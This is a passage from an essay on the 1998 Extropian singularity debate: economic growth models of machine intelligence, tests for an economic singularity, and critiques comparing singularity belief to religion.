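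2. Running a mind faster gives it no better ideas about intelligence, and it still has to wait for the results of experiments.
3. A few superfast minds would make little difference. Millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but no sudden break.
4. Even a true superintelligence would depend on equipment and on slower people and companies.
5. Companies take a long time to reorganise around new technology. They had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

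He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever but continuous.

The first premise is the weakest. Programmers can copy software and undo the changes they test on it, but neuroscientists cannot do either with a colleague's brain. More's own third premise also allows for millions of fast minds, which factories might produce far sooner than families and universities could raise and train as many scientists. His last two premises are stronger because they apply however clever the machines are.

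Vinge mostly replied to More by describing how AI might fail altogether. He also said he hoped for a slow transition, which "would be ever so much safer". On speed, he referred More to his reply to Bostrom, where he had repeated his 1993 essay's comparison with natural selection. That comparison concerns thinking, so it does not answer More's point about equipment and institutions. Vinge gave a better answer in his reply to Sandberg, where he expected new infrastructure to become so superior and so easy to install that owners would have to scrap even enormous investments in the old kind. If so, companies would reorganise much faster than they had around computers, though somebody would still have to build the new equipment.

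### Workers that factories can make

Hanson's 1998 model assumes that investors keep the preferences that evolution gave people and that population growth does not double. Uploads or AI could undermine both assumptions.

He derived the 3% discount rate from genetics. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should lead parents to value resources for a child a generation later half as much as resources for themselves now. Halving over a 23-year generation works out to 3% a year. An upload that makes an exact copy of itself passes on everything, so this reason for impatience disappears. But patience alone cannot make growth explode, because in the first equation, with a equal to 1, reducing the discount rate p from 3% to zero adds only three percentage points to growth at any given return.

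Labour matters much more. On 30 September 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a second model, in which machines could replace workers as well as help them. In the full paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from an equation that can be written as

growth = (T + Ln + Mc)/(1 − K − M)

T is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), n is human population growth (1.5%) and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, which halves their price every two years). L, M and K measure how strongly output depends on human labour, computers and all other capital. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5.

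These figures give growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. When machines can do every human job, human labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, so L falls to zero and M rises to 0.27. Growth becomes (1% + 0.27 × 35%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. The boom comes from cheaper computers and workers that factories can make, two of the causes that Hanson later gave in his 2008 article.

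Wages would then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. After ten years they would be about 3% of their starting level, which might be too little to live on. People who kept a constant share of the capital could still become much richer, but anyone with only labour to sell would be in serious trouble.

Growth would also have to give the savers in Hanson's first model the return they demand, which would be about 46% a year if human consumption grew in line with output. At that return, people would have to invest about three-quarters of output, compared with roughly a quarter today. Impatience would not prevent the boom, but people would have to postpone much of its benefit.

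Hanson called his figures conservative, but some depend heavily on his assumptions. Raising all three weights by a fifth cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. Keeping some jobs for humans, because customers value being served by a real person, lengthens it only to 27 months. In another version, where technology improves with experience, moving jobs with a weight of just 0.009 from people to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 0.01 makes growth accelerate without limit. Computers have almost certainly taken over that much work since 1998 without any such effect, so that version cannot be right with those numbers.

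He also replaced the sudden switch with a range of jobs that machines take over one by one. In his example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large three-quarters of the way along the range as it is a quarter of the way along. Machines could still go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if computer prices kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. This addresses part of More's case, since scarce workers would no longer hold the economy back. But in the model, new machines are ready for work as soon as somebody pays for them, which leaves out the delays in building and reorganising that More emphasised.

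### Nordhaus's tests

The American economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. He argued that whether growth explodes depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people switch to whatever becomes cheaper. If it is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on the cheaper thing. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the economy ends up growing at the pace of whatever improves most slowly.

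Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, capital that becomes 10% more productive every year and an elasticity of 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, but growth explodes after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet wages also soar because total income grows faster than labour's share shrinks. This rise in wages is the opposite of Hanson's forecast, because machines in the simulation never become perfect substitutes for people.

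He then tested seven signs of an approaching singularity, mostly against American data.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly the other way | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
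| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | No |

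Nordhaus dated the singularity to the point when growth passes 20% a year, which in his simulation happens once capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the recent trend continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

Hal Varian, an economist whom Hanson had invited to the 1998 discussion and who by then worked at Google, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus estimated the unmeasured value of personal internet use at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of American output. Spread over twenty years, this missing output would add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth.

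Hanson thought Nordhaus's paper set a good standard. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he stressed that the data contradicted four of the six predictions about production and that the best estimates put the elasticity between labour and capital below 1. He asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. His own model of machine intelligence suggests that Nordhaus's tests might give a late warning, because they measure how well computers replaced people when computers could do only a few jobs, and the elasticity could rise as machines learn to do the rest.

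### The signs in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues the exercise with twelve indicators. On 1 July it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising for years, and the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence under the method, so neither rating shows an acceleration. Output growth and productivity growth are still rated neutral.

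The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the capital-to-output ratio. If machines could run the economy without labour, each machine might produce more and more, which would lower the ratio. One of Nordhaus's five negative results may therefore not count against a singularity.

Real interest rates, one of the four mild signs, connect the tracker with Hanson's first equation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return. Rates are high but within their historical range, which suggests that investors do not expect an imminent explosion, though government borrowing also affects rates.

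The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had sounded more confident in February. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, but output growth stayed healthy. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms used less labour. In the computer boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth accelerated to about 5% a year. The comparison is a good reason for caution, because one year of weak hiring can produce the same figures as a useful new technology.

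Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. In their model, the projected investment is justified only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is evidence that the companies expect such a boom, but companies have been wrong about booms before.

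### Weak links

Most economists who doubt that AI will soon make growth explode rely on a modern version of Hanson's bottleneck argument. In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Conversable Economist repeats Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because one part failed.

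Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, while nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
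|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all human work | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating all the work a person could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would make the economy only about a fifth larger. The increase would also happen only once, and growth could then return to its old rate. Hanson had argued similarly in his commentary on Vinge that a one-time gain in intelligence raises output once but does not by itself make it grow faster afterwards.

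When σ is 1, every entry in the table becomes infinite. Hanson's model of machine intelligence assumes this value, which is why a few jobs reserved for humans slowed its growth so little. With a σ of 0.3, those jobs would come to dominate the economy. The choice of σ therefore accounts for much of the difference between his forecast and theirs.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that speeds up research and so leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. But that scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

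In the slower scenario, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never manage the last 3%. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second. If this is right, we cannot tell from today's growth figures whether growth will ever explode.

Their history of automation is less solid than these results suggest. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Its answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

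Peter McCluskey, one of the 1998 commentators, thinks they underestimate the speed of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario in the version he discusses reaches 13%. Output would double in under three years at his rate and in nearly six at theirs. Either rate would be revolutionary by historical standards. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously people take bottlenecks.

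Bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion if machines can remove them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Production generates data, which lets machines take over more tasks, and a more automated economy can build up capital faster and so produce more data. In the model, data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite at a finite date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data among the bottlenecks in AI research itself.

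The weak links that are hardest to remove may be physical tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that some things people do easily, such as moving about and handling objects, are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task done also grows without limit, or when one more unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Even with unlimited computing power, people would keep some work if a single essential physical task remained impossible to automate at any cost. But if a robot could do the task at a large but finite cost, unlimited computing power would eventually cover that cost. Hanson's third condition therefore depends heavily on robots, because an economy in which thinking is almost free still needs people or machines to do physical work such as building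 power stations.

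## The charge of religion inside the transhumanist movement

Members of the list accused both forecasters and those who thought forecasting hopeless of reasoning like religious believers. Some, including a few who expected the singularity to happen, said the same of the idea as a whole. They meant quite different things by the comparison, so answering one complaint often leaves another unanswered.

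### Belief by consensus

On 20 July 1998 Clemmensen answered Hanson's appeal to knowledge that people cannot put into equations. He wrote that a demand for first principles might be too strict, but that "weakening it is dangerous", because human insight had also led to a consensus behind Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology.

Only one of these is a religion. Clemmensen seems to have picked them because in each case many people, some very intelligent, agreed on something he thought false. Hanson had also written that people who know nothing about a subject can learn about it if they make the effort. Clemmensen answered that humans can build "enormous intricate philosophical structures", evidently meaning that a body of thought can become large and detailed without becoming knowledge.

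Clemmensen called Hanson's paper on colonisation well reasoned. He objected mainly to what he thought it assumed about superintelligences, not to its models.

Stating every assumption makes such questioning easier, but it isn't enough to clear a model of the charge. In 1650 Archbishop James Ussher dated the creation of the world to 4004 BC, largely by adding up the ages and reigns given in the Bible. Anyone could check his sums and see what he had assumed. But he took the text to be reliable history, and careful arithmetic could not have shown him that it wasn't. A model also needs to imply something observable that might turn out to be false.

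Hanson's colonisation model can be tested only in part. It describes traces that astronomers might find, but Hanson accepted that the model could still be right if they found none. Clemmensen's charge has some force here, because the model is much easier to support with evidence than to refute.

The charge of religion does not fit Hanson's 1998 paper on investment, because its forecast can be tested against evidence. The savings ratio the paper relied on has since fallen below Hanson's trend line, which counts against the forecast, although it may still come true.

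Religious groups have often survived a failed prophecy by moving the date. Hanson also moved his dates several times, but he did so because he had changed the data or the curve. He published both, so others could look for mistakes, as Finney did.

Clemmensen aimed the charge of religion at insight that people cannot put into equations. The charge also fits Hanson's separate claim that experts on banking and art already know things relevant to those fields after the singularity, though Clemmensen answered that claim in other ways. A banker who misjudges borrowers learns from it when some of them default, but no such feedback corrects a banker's opinions about the finances of superintelligences. Hanson could have answered by asking such experts for probabilities on questions about the nearer future and scoring their answers, in the spirit of his comparison with 1898.

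Clemmensen's own forecast was weak by the same standard. He thought a singularity very probable within a century because he extrapolated Moore's law, which nobody had derived from first principles. Many people on the list agreed with him, but by his own argument, their agreement should not have reassured him.

Hanson replied the next day but did not address the religious comparison. He defended the colonisation paper, saying he assumed only that some parts of humanity's descendants would expand, using varied strategies. He was puzzled by the idea of a "singular" SI and asked whether it would not divide itself into modules to deal with complexity.

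Clemmensen had also objected that an SI would control its own motives. Hanson answered that this was nothing new, since cultures had chosen what to teach their impressionable young for thousands of years, yet selection had still greatly affected which cultures exist today. This is a fair reply about motives, but it also suggests how what Clemmensen warned about could happen. If selection helps determine which cultures last, a false belief may become common because it helps a culture spread, so agreement among people who grew up with a belief is poor evidence for it.

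### Leitl's mirage

On 21 July Leitl wrote that it was dangerous to think anyone could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because such forecasts offered a "mirage" of sensible planning. He objected to false confidence and did not mention religion.

He distrusted both forms in which Hanson might have offered his knowledge, intuitive insight and mathematics. He thought people could not communicate intuitive insights, and that a graph or table was harder to misread than a verbal description. But he was also wary of people who carry numbers around and of those who believe that mathematics fits the real world perfectly. He wished for a common formal language for expressing intuitive insights, and speculated that a wearable computer might help. Even with such a language, he thought a specialist in food webs would be a totally unreliable guide, though a better one than a banker.

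Hanson pointed out that the poor record of old predictions had nothing to do with a singularity, and asked whether people should never try to imagine the future decades ahead. Leitl replied, in a passage Hanson quoted on 22 July, that of course they should, as long as they did not think their forecasts were "graven in stone". This concession left little more of Leitl's charge than a warning against overconfidence, which Hanson had no reason to reject, since he had been asking for probabilities all along.

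Leitl's own picture of the future was much closer to religion than anything in Hanson's models. He wrote that a person who went through the singularity would come out a god.

### The will of God

Sandberg made the best-known comparison in the other direction. He thought transcension was the most dangerous of his three kinds of singularity because it was the most overwhelming. He complained that many discussions of it ended with somebody saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, just as religious believers end discussions with "It is the Will of God". He added that people easily came to see transcension as destiny, which left many feeling helpless before something all-powerful.

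Ceasing to ask questions and feeling helpless are separate faults, and a person may have one without the other. Nielsen's list of things that physics forbids answers the first, since it shows that people can learn something about any superintelligence. Answering the second requires identifying a choice that people can make now and explaining how it would change the result.

Admitting ignorance need not resemble appealing to God's will. Physicists say that nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and they learned this by investigating atoms. Sandberg's charge therefore depends on whether a person has a reason for thinking the future unknowable. Clemmensen's reason was a six-step argument about motives. The argument has serious gaps, but he set it out so that others could look for them, and he kept answering objections. The charge applies better to Leitl's claim that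 gods are incomprehensible by definition, because further inquiry cannot overturn a definition.

Hanson quoted Sandberg's remark in his commentary on Vinge, but shortened it so that it mentioned only Christians. He complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for analysing the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge quoted the request in full but only defended his own speculation about superhumans. This gave his followers permission to analyse the subject, but it did not rebuke anybody, as Hanson had asked. Hanson's complaint was about how some people behaved on a mailing list, so no argument about superintelligence could have settled it.

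### Powers beyond comprehension

Sullivan had made a blunter accusation about two years before the others. In July 1998 Hanson sent the list a link to an essay that Sullivan had forgotten writing, and Sullivan said he was not ashamed of it. He had written it in reply to Yudkowsky, who, as Sullivan remembered it, believed that vastly superhuman minds, or "Powers", could find out why there is something rather than nothing. Sullivan granted that there could be minds whose thoughts humans are intrinsically unable to understand, but he had seen nothing to indicate that belief in them was "anything more than religious faith".

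Sandberg objected to people who stop asking questions, whereas Sullivan objected to people who confidently answer a question without evidence.

Sullivan supported his view with an example from arithmetic. People may find the number line obvious because some of their brain cells are arranged like one, and he guessed that dogs have something similar. People have gone beyond the numbers built into their brains, which a dog cannot do. A Power might find infinite numbers just as obvious because they were built into it, but humans have already worked out how such numbers behave. Sullivan therefore thought that being born with that knowledge would be "rather philosophically unprofound".

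He also described a diagram from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it represents the truths that a systematic procedure can reach. If the tree stood for everything humans have learned, a newborn Power might know every branch by instinct and quickly explore several more layers. The Power would still be inside the square, and a patient human might be able to follow it there.

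To answer Sullivan, a believer in such Powers would have to give a reason to think there are thoughts no human could follow even with unlimited time and help. Limited memory is a possible reason. Sullivan accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold, but he regarded this as only a difference of degree. The difference may matter more than he allowed, since an idea that no person can hold in mind is beyond human understanding for most practical purposes.

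Leitl thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass other animals. Sullivan replied that it was no more presumptuous than supposing that no future programming language will compute things that existing ones cannot. The comparison is good for computation, because every general model that mathematicians have proposed as a realistic description of step-by-step calculation has turned out to have the same limits. Whether it also applies to understanding depends on whether understanding is a kind of computation, which is a separate question.

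Sullivan's own thesis, which he called "very vague", was that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things. He added that he might never know if he was wrong, because a person who met a truly incomprehensible thought might take it for noise. His thesis is therefore also very hard to refute, and Yudkowsky could have called it faith. Sullivan's position is still the stronger, because he could cite what people have already understood, and nobody could give an example of a thought that humans are unable to understand.

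### A long line of earlier hopes

Brin, Broderick and More compared the idea of a singularity itself to religion, regardless of whether it could be predicted. Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". For most of history, people who hoped for a higher state of being had relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, but in the last century or so some had relied on knowledge and skill instead. His examples included eugenics, the nuclear power enthusiasts of the 1950s, the space colony enthusiasts of the 1970s and 1980s, and those, including many Extropians, who expected encryption and online anonymity to bring ultimate freedom.

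Brin also listed Marxists and Freudians. Clemmensen had cited both groups that summer to criticize people who thought they could forecast the world after the singularity. Brin was criticizing people who believed in the singularity at all.

Brin's complaint is partly about temperament. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in salvation outside it, and that this outlook appealed to bright people whom society had treated unkindly. This may well explain why somebody joins a mailing list, but it has no bearing on whether computers will surpass people. His historical point is more useful, because if most earlier promises of this kind failed, a newcomer who knows nothing else about the singularity should start out doubtful.

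How doubtful a person should remain depends on the other evidence. Suppose one in fifty such promises comes true, so the newcomer starts by giving the singularity a 2% chance. The newcomer then learns something about it that is twenty times as common among true promises as among false ones, perhaps that engineers can already build a crude version of the machine. The probability rises to about 29%, which is much higher than 2% but still low because of the earlier failures.

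Some of Brin's examples are also hard to count as failures, because the technology worked even though it did not bring the salvation people expected. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, but reactors still produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

After giving this warning, Brin declared that he believed a singularity was highly likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He explained that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so humanity would have to become wiser very quickly or perish. That is a reason to want a singularity, or at least wiser people, but it doesn't make one likely. Brin also said that people in the West had never been better educated, which is some evidence. But his main reason is a clear case of the wishful thinking he had just described.

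Broderick called the suggestion of a technological singularity "profoundly suspect" because people had heard such prophecies before in religious accounts of the end times. He thought it a pity that the expected date fell so near "the dates proposed by the superstitious". Vinge repeated the remark with approval. He added that superhuman intelligence had been a comforting goal at a distance of a million years, but that the prospect of it in the near future was unsettling.

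The coincidence would be damaging if the approaching year 2000 had influenced the estimates. A forecaster can answer the charge by showing how to reach the same date without relying on the calendar. The Extropians' FAQ did this, since its sixteen doublings of computer performance would take 32 years from any starting point. But the choice of threshold left plenty of room for hope to affect the result. The 1992 workshop's estimates of the brain's power implied dates decades apart, so someone who wanted a singularity within his own lifetime could find respectable figures that predicted one, and the temptation to do so was strong for people who hoped it would also save them from dying.

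The most careful use of the comparison came from More in 1998. He wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes, and that it deserved critical examination precisely because it was so attractive. He then turned to its assumptions about speed and did not mention religion again. In this version, the singularity's resemblance to religion is a reason to check an argument for it more carefully than usual, and proponents can answer the comparison only with an argument that survives the check.

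In a published exchange with Kurzweil in 2002, More worried instead that the idea of the singularity would encourage people to wait for it passively. He thought Vinge's 1993 essay came close to a "Future Rapture" where it imagines all the old rules disappearing "in the blink of an eye". The phrase recalls St Paul's promise that the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye".

This charge is that the belief makes people passive, and believers can rebut it by acting. Their passivity would not show whether the belief is true, since an accurate forecast of rain can also persuade a farmer to stop watering. The charge also did not fit Yudkowsky, who intended to build the superhuman AI himself.

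It was hard to find a term without religious associations. McCluskey complained that the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect everything to change at once, and proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge liked "the transcendence" but noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations.

### Vinge's admission and Yudkowsky's scripture

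Vinge conceded more than he needed to in his reply to Brin, writing that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied such a bias was at least deceiving himself. The admission does not weaken his arguments, because a person can hope for a conclusion and still have good reasons for it. But it gives readers a reason to look for mistakes in the steps that lead towards what he wanted.

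Vinge applied this to himself when he read Yudkowsky's commentary, which moved him deeply. He noticed that it presented the singularity as both good and almost inevitable. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, and that together they persuade people whether or not they are true. He added that sometimes both are true, and recommended comparing events as they happen with the scenarios people had imagined.

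Yudkowsky's commentary gave him good reason to be careful. It calls the final stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture" and declares that the author's first allegiance is to the Singularity and not to humanity. It presents as a fact that every civilisation in the cosmos reaches a singularity unless it dies out first, although nobody had observed even one other civilisation. (Yudkowsky explained that he wrote "fact" because English has no word for an informed guess.)

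Yudkowsky's defence of the outcome comes closest to theology. He wrote that if superintelligent beings exterminated somebody, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree with them once made equally intelligent. Believers who explain every disaster as part of a good God's plan argue in much the same way, and no event could prove either argument wrong. To answer the charge of religion, Yudkowsky would have had to name an outcome that he would accept as bad. He partly addressed this by admitting that he might be badly mistaken if morality was arbitrary, but he did not say how anyone could tell.

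Yudkowsky (1998) also parodied the whole argument in *Singularity debate*, nineteen verses in the style of the King James Bible dated 18 September 1998. In the verses, the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician learns that it is self-referential and therefore unknowable. Hanson the economist learns that it will proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions". Science-fiction authors, who have seen their books lose shelf space to rubbish and their space programme lose its funding, conclude that poor infrastructure will bring down the superintelligent. The "watchers of memes" have seen many similar ideas, all of them stupid, and suspect another apocalypse. Yudkowsky includes himself as a man who loved intelligence and so exalted the Singularity above everything else.

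Despite its biblical style, the parody faults the debaters for trusting their own fields above others they knew only as amateurs, not for being religious. This criticism applies equally to people who made forecasts and people who refused to, and it treats the charge of religion as one more professional habit. That is a little too easy on Yudkowsky, because a scholar of apocalyptic beliefs may be right when he recognises one. The remedy would be for each debater to have specialists from the other fields check the steps he took on trust.

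Yudkowsky had given an example a little over two hours earlier, in his reply to Hanson about Moore's law, which is also in Hanson's selection of posts. He wrote that he had only a good amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology, but that Drexler assured him fast machinery was possible. If Drexler ever doubted that anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky wrote, he would assure Drexler that this seemed even more likely than nanotechnology.

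## The charge of religion from scholars and journalists

Most scholars and journalists who compared the singularity to religion were thinking of Ray Kurzweil, whose books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached far more readers than the Extropians' list did. Few had Hanson's growth models in mind. But Kurzweil, like Hanson, extrapolated from data and gave dates, so some complaints about him may apply to Hanson too.

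### Kurzweil's curves and dates

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, including the evolution of technology, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so progress keeps speeding up. His main evidence is the amount of computing that $1,000 buys, which he traced through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each kind of hardware improves along an S-shaped curve, and he argued that engineers find a replacement as the old kind nears its limit, so the overall trend continues.

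He calculated that the singularity would come in 2045. He estimated that one brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second and multiplied that by 10<sup>10</sup> people to get 10<sup>26</sup> for humanity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would have about a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

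In *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Kurzweil had simply wanted a date distant enough to be plausible but close enough for most readers to live to see. Another recalled his billionfold ratio of machine intelligence to that of all human brains. The ratio explains the date, but Kurzweil had no strong reason to choose a billion. If he had required machines only to equal all human brains, his curve would have given a date in the 2020s.

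| What Kurzweil forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer has the processing power of a brain | 2010 | Happened two or three years late |
| $1,000 in 1999 money buys the same power | 2019 | Missed |
| A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

The second forecast missed by a wide margin. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. A leading graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, roughly $1,000 in 1999 money, reached a sixth of that speed in its lowest-precision arithmetic and about a two-hundredth in ordinary arithmetic. To rise from those speeds to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double every six or seven months, nearly twice as fast as the fastest pace Kurzweil had found.

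The forecast that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029 looks much better. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that the forecast would come true, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much easier version in 2025, with five-minute conversations, and judges took the AI model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil may well be right about 2029, though partly for the wrong reasons. He expected engineers to get there largely by copying the workings of the brain, whereas AI companies got this far by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, using thousands of expensive chips.

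The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who thought Kurzweil's evidence lacked scientific rigour. A chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer is especially weak. The gaps between its milestones shrink towards the present, but they would on almost any such list, because people remember recent events in more detail. A scholar who drew up a similar list in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Hanson's record of world output does not have this fault, because nobody chose which events to include, although its oldest figures are very uncertain.

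### The pattern of apocalypse and salvation

Critics often call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals imagine it, Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The phrase goes back at least to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi's review of the book, quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of a novel.

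MacLeod's joke is less damaging than it sounds, because the nerds' Rapture does happen in his story. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in the book, and that he found it interesting to see what MacLeod considered their worst crimes.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, turned the comparison into an argument. He calls the belief "Apocalyptic AI" and finds it mainly in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. As Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

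1. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers saw a divided world, felt alienated from it, and expected a glorious new one whose inhabitants would have transformed bodies.
2. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world too, into mind and body, or machine and biology.
3. They are alienated from it because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
4. They expect a new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds.
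5. They have therefore borrowed the structure of their forecasts from religion.

Geraci adds that the order of events is similar. In the Book of Revelation, Christ rules on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions, technology first makes a paradise on Earth, and then machine life displaces biological life and spreads through the universe.

Similarity to religion is weak evidence of borrowing from it, since most plans to end a great evil involve a miserable present, a turning point and a better future. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The last natural case occurred in 1977, though the plan could have been called a millennial hope when it began.

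Geraci offers better evidence in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. He traces the belief in uploading and transcendent machines to the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture, and notes that other approaches to robots are common in Japan. If engineers working with the same chips imagine different futures in different cultures, religion may well have shaped what some of them hope for. That would explain why Kurzweil's readers look forward to uploading, but it wouldn't settle whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

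The pattern fits Hanson's forecasts poorly, because the futures he describes are not much like heaven. He does expect uploads, but he also expects wages to collapse, and his space colonists exhaust themselves in a race.

Hanson's growth curve also lacks the sudden break that makes the singularity look like an apocalypse. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) divides the usual idea of a singularity into acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, and gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the first two and rejects the third. Chaisson measures how much energy flows through each gram of a system to trace a continuous evolution from galaxies through living things to machines, in which superintelligence would be one more step. Hanson's next growth mode would be far more abrupt, but in his example it still builds up over about six years.

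### Hughes's charge and Yudkowsky's reply

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist who disliked the Extropians' libertarian politics, made some of the most specific accusations. In an essay on the politics of transhumanism, he traced the idea of the singularity to an impulse found in many cultures to expect a perfect age. He called it a vision of "techno-Rapture" for secular, alienated, fairly powerless technology enthusiasts. He argued that it led Extropians to dismiss the dangers of new technology. He also thought it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action, and it would raise up a skilled elite while probably wiping out everyone else.

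Yudkowsky replied on 6 January 2002, partly on factual points. He said he could claim to have been the most worried person on the list when it debated how to defend against runaway nanotechnology. He could recall only two people who had treated the singularity as something to survive alone, and others had quickly marginalized them. He also looked up the article Hughes had cited for the religious origin of the idea and found that it mentioned the singularity only in passing, without evidence.

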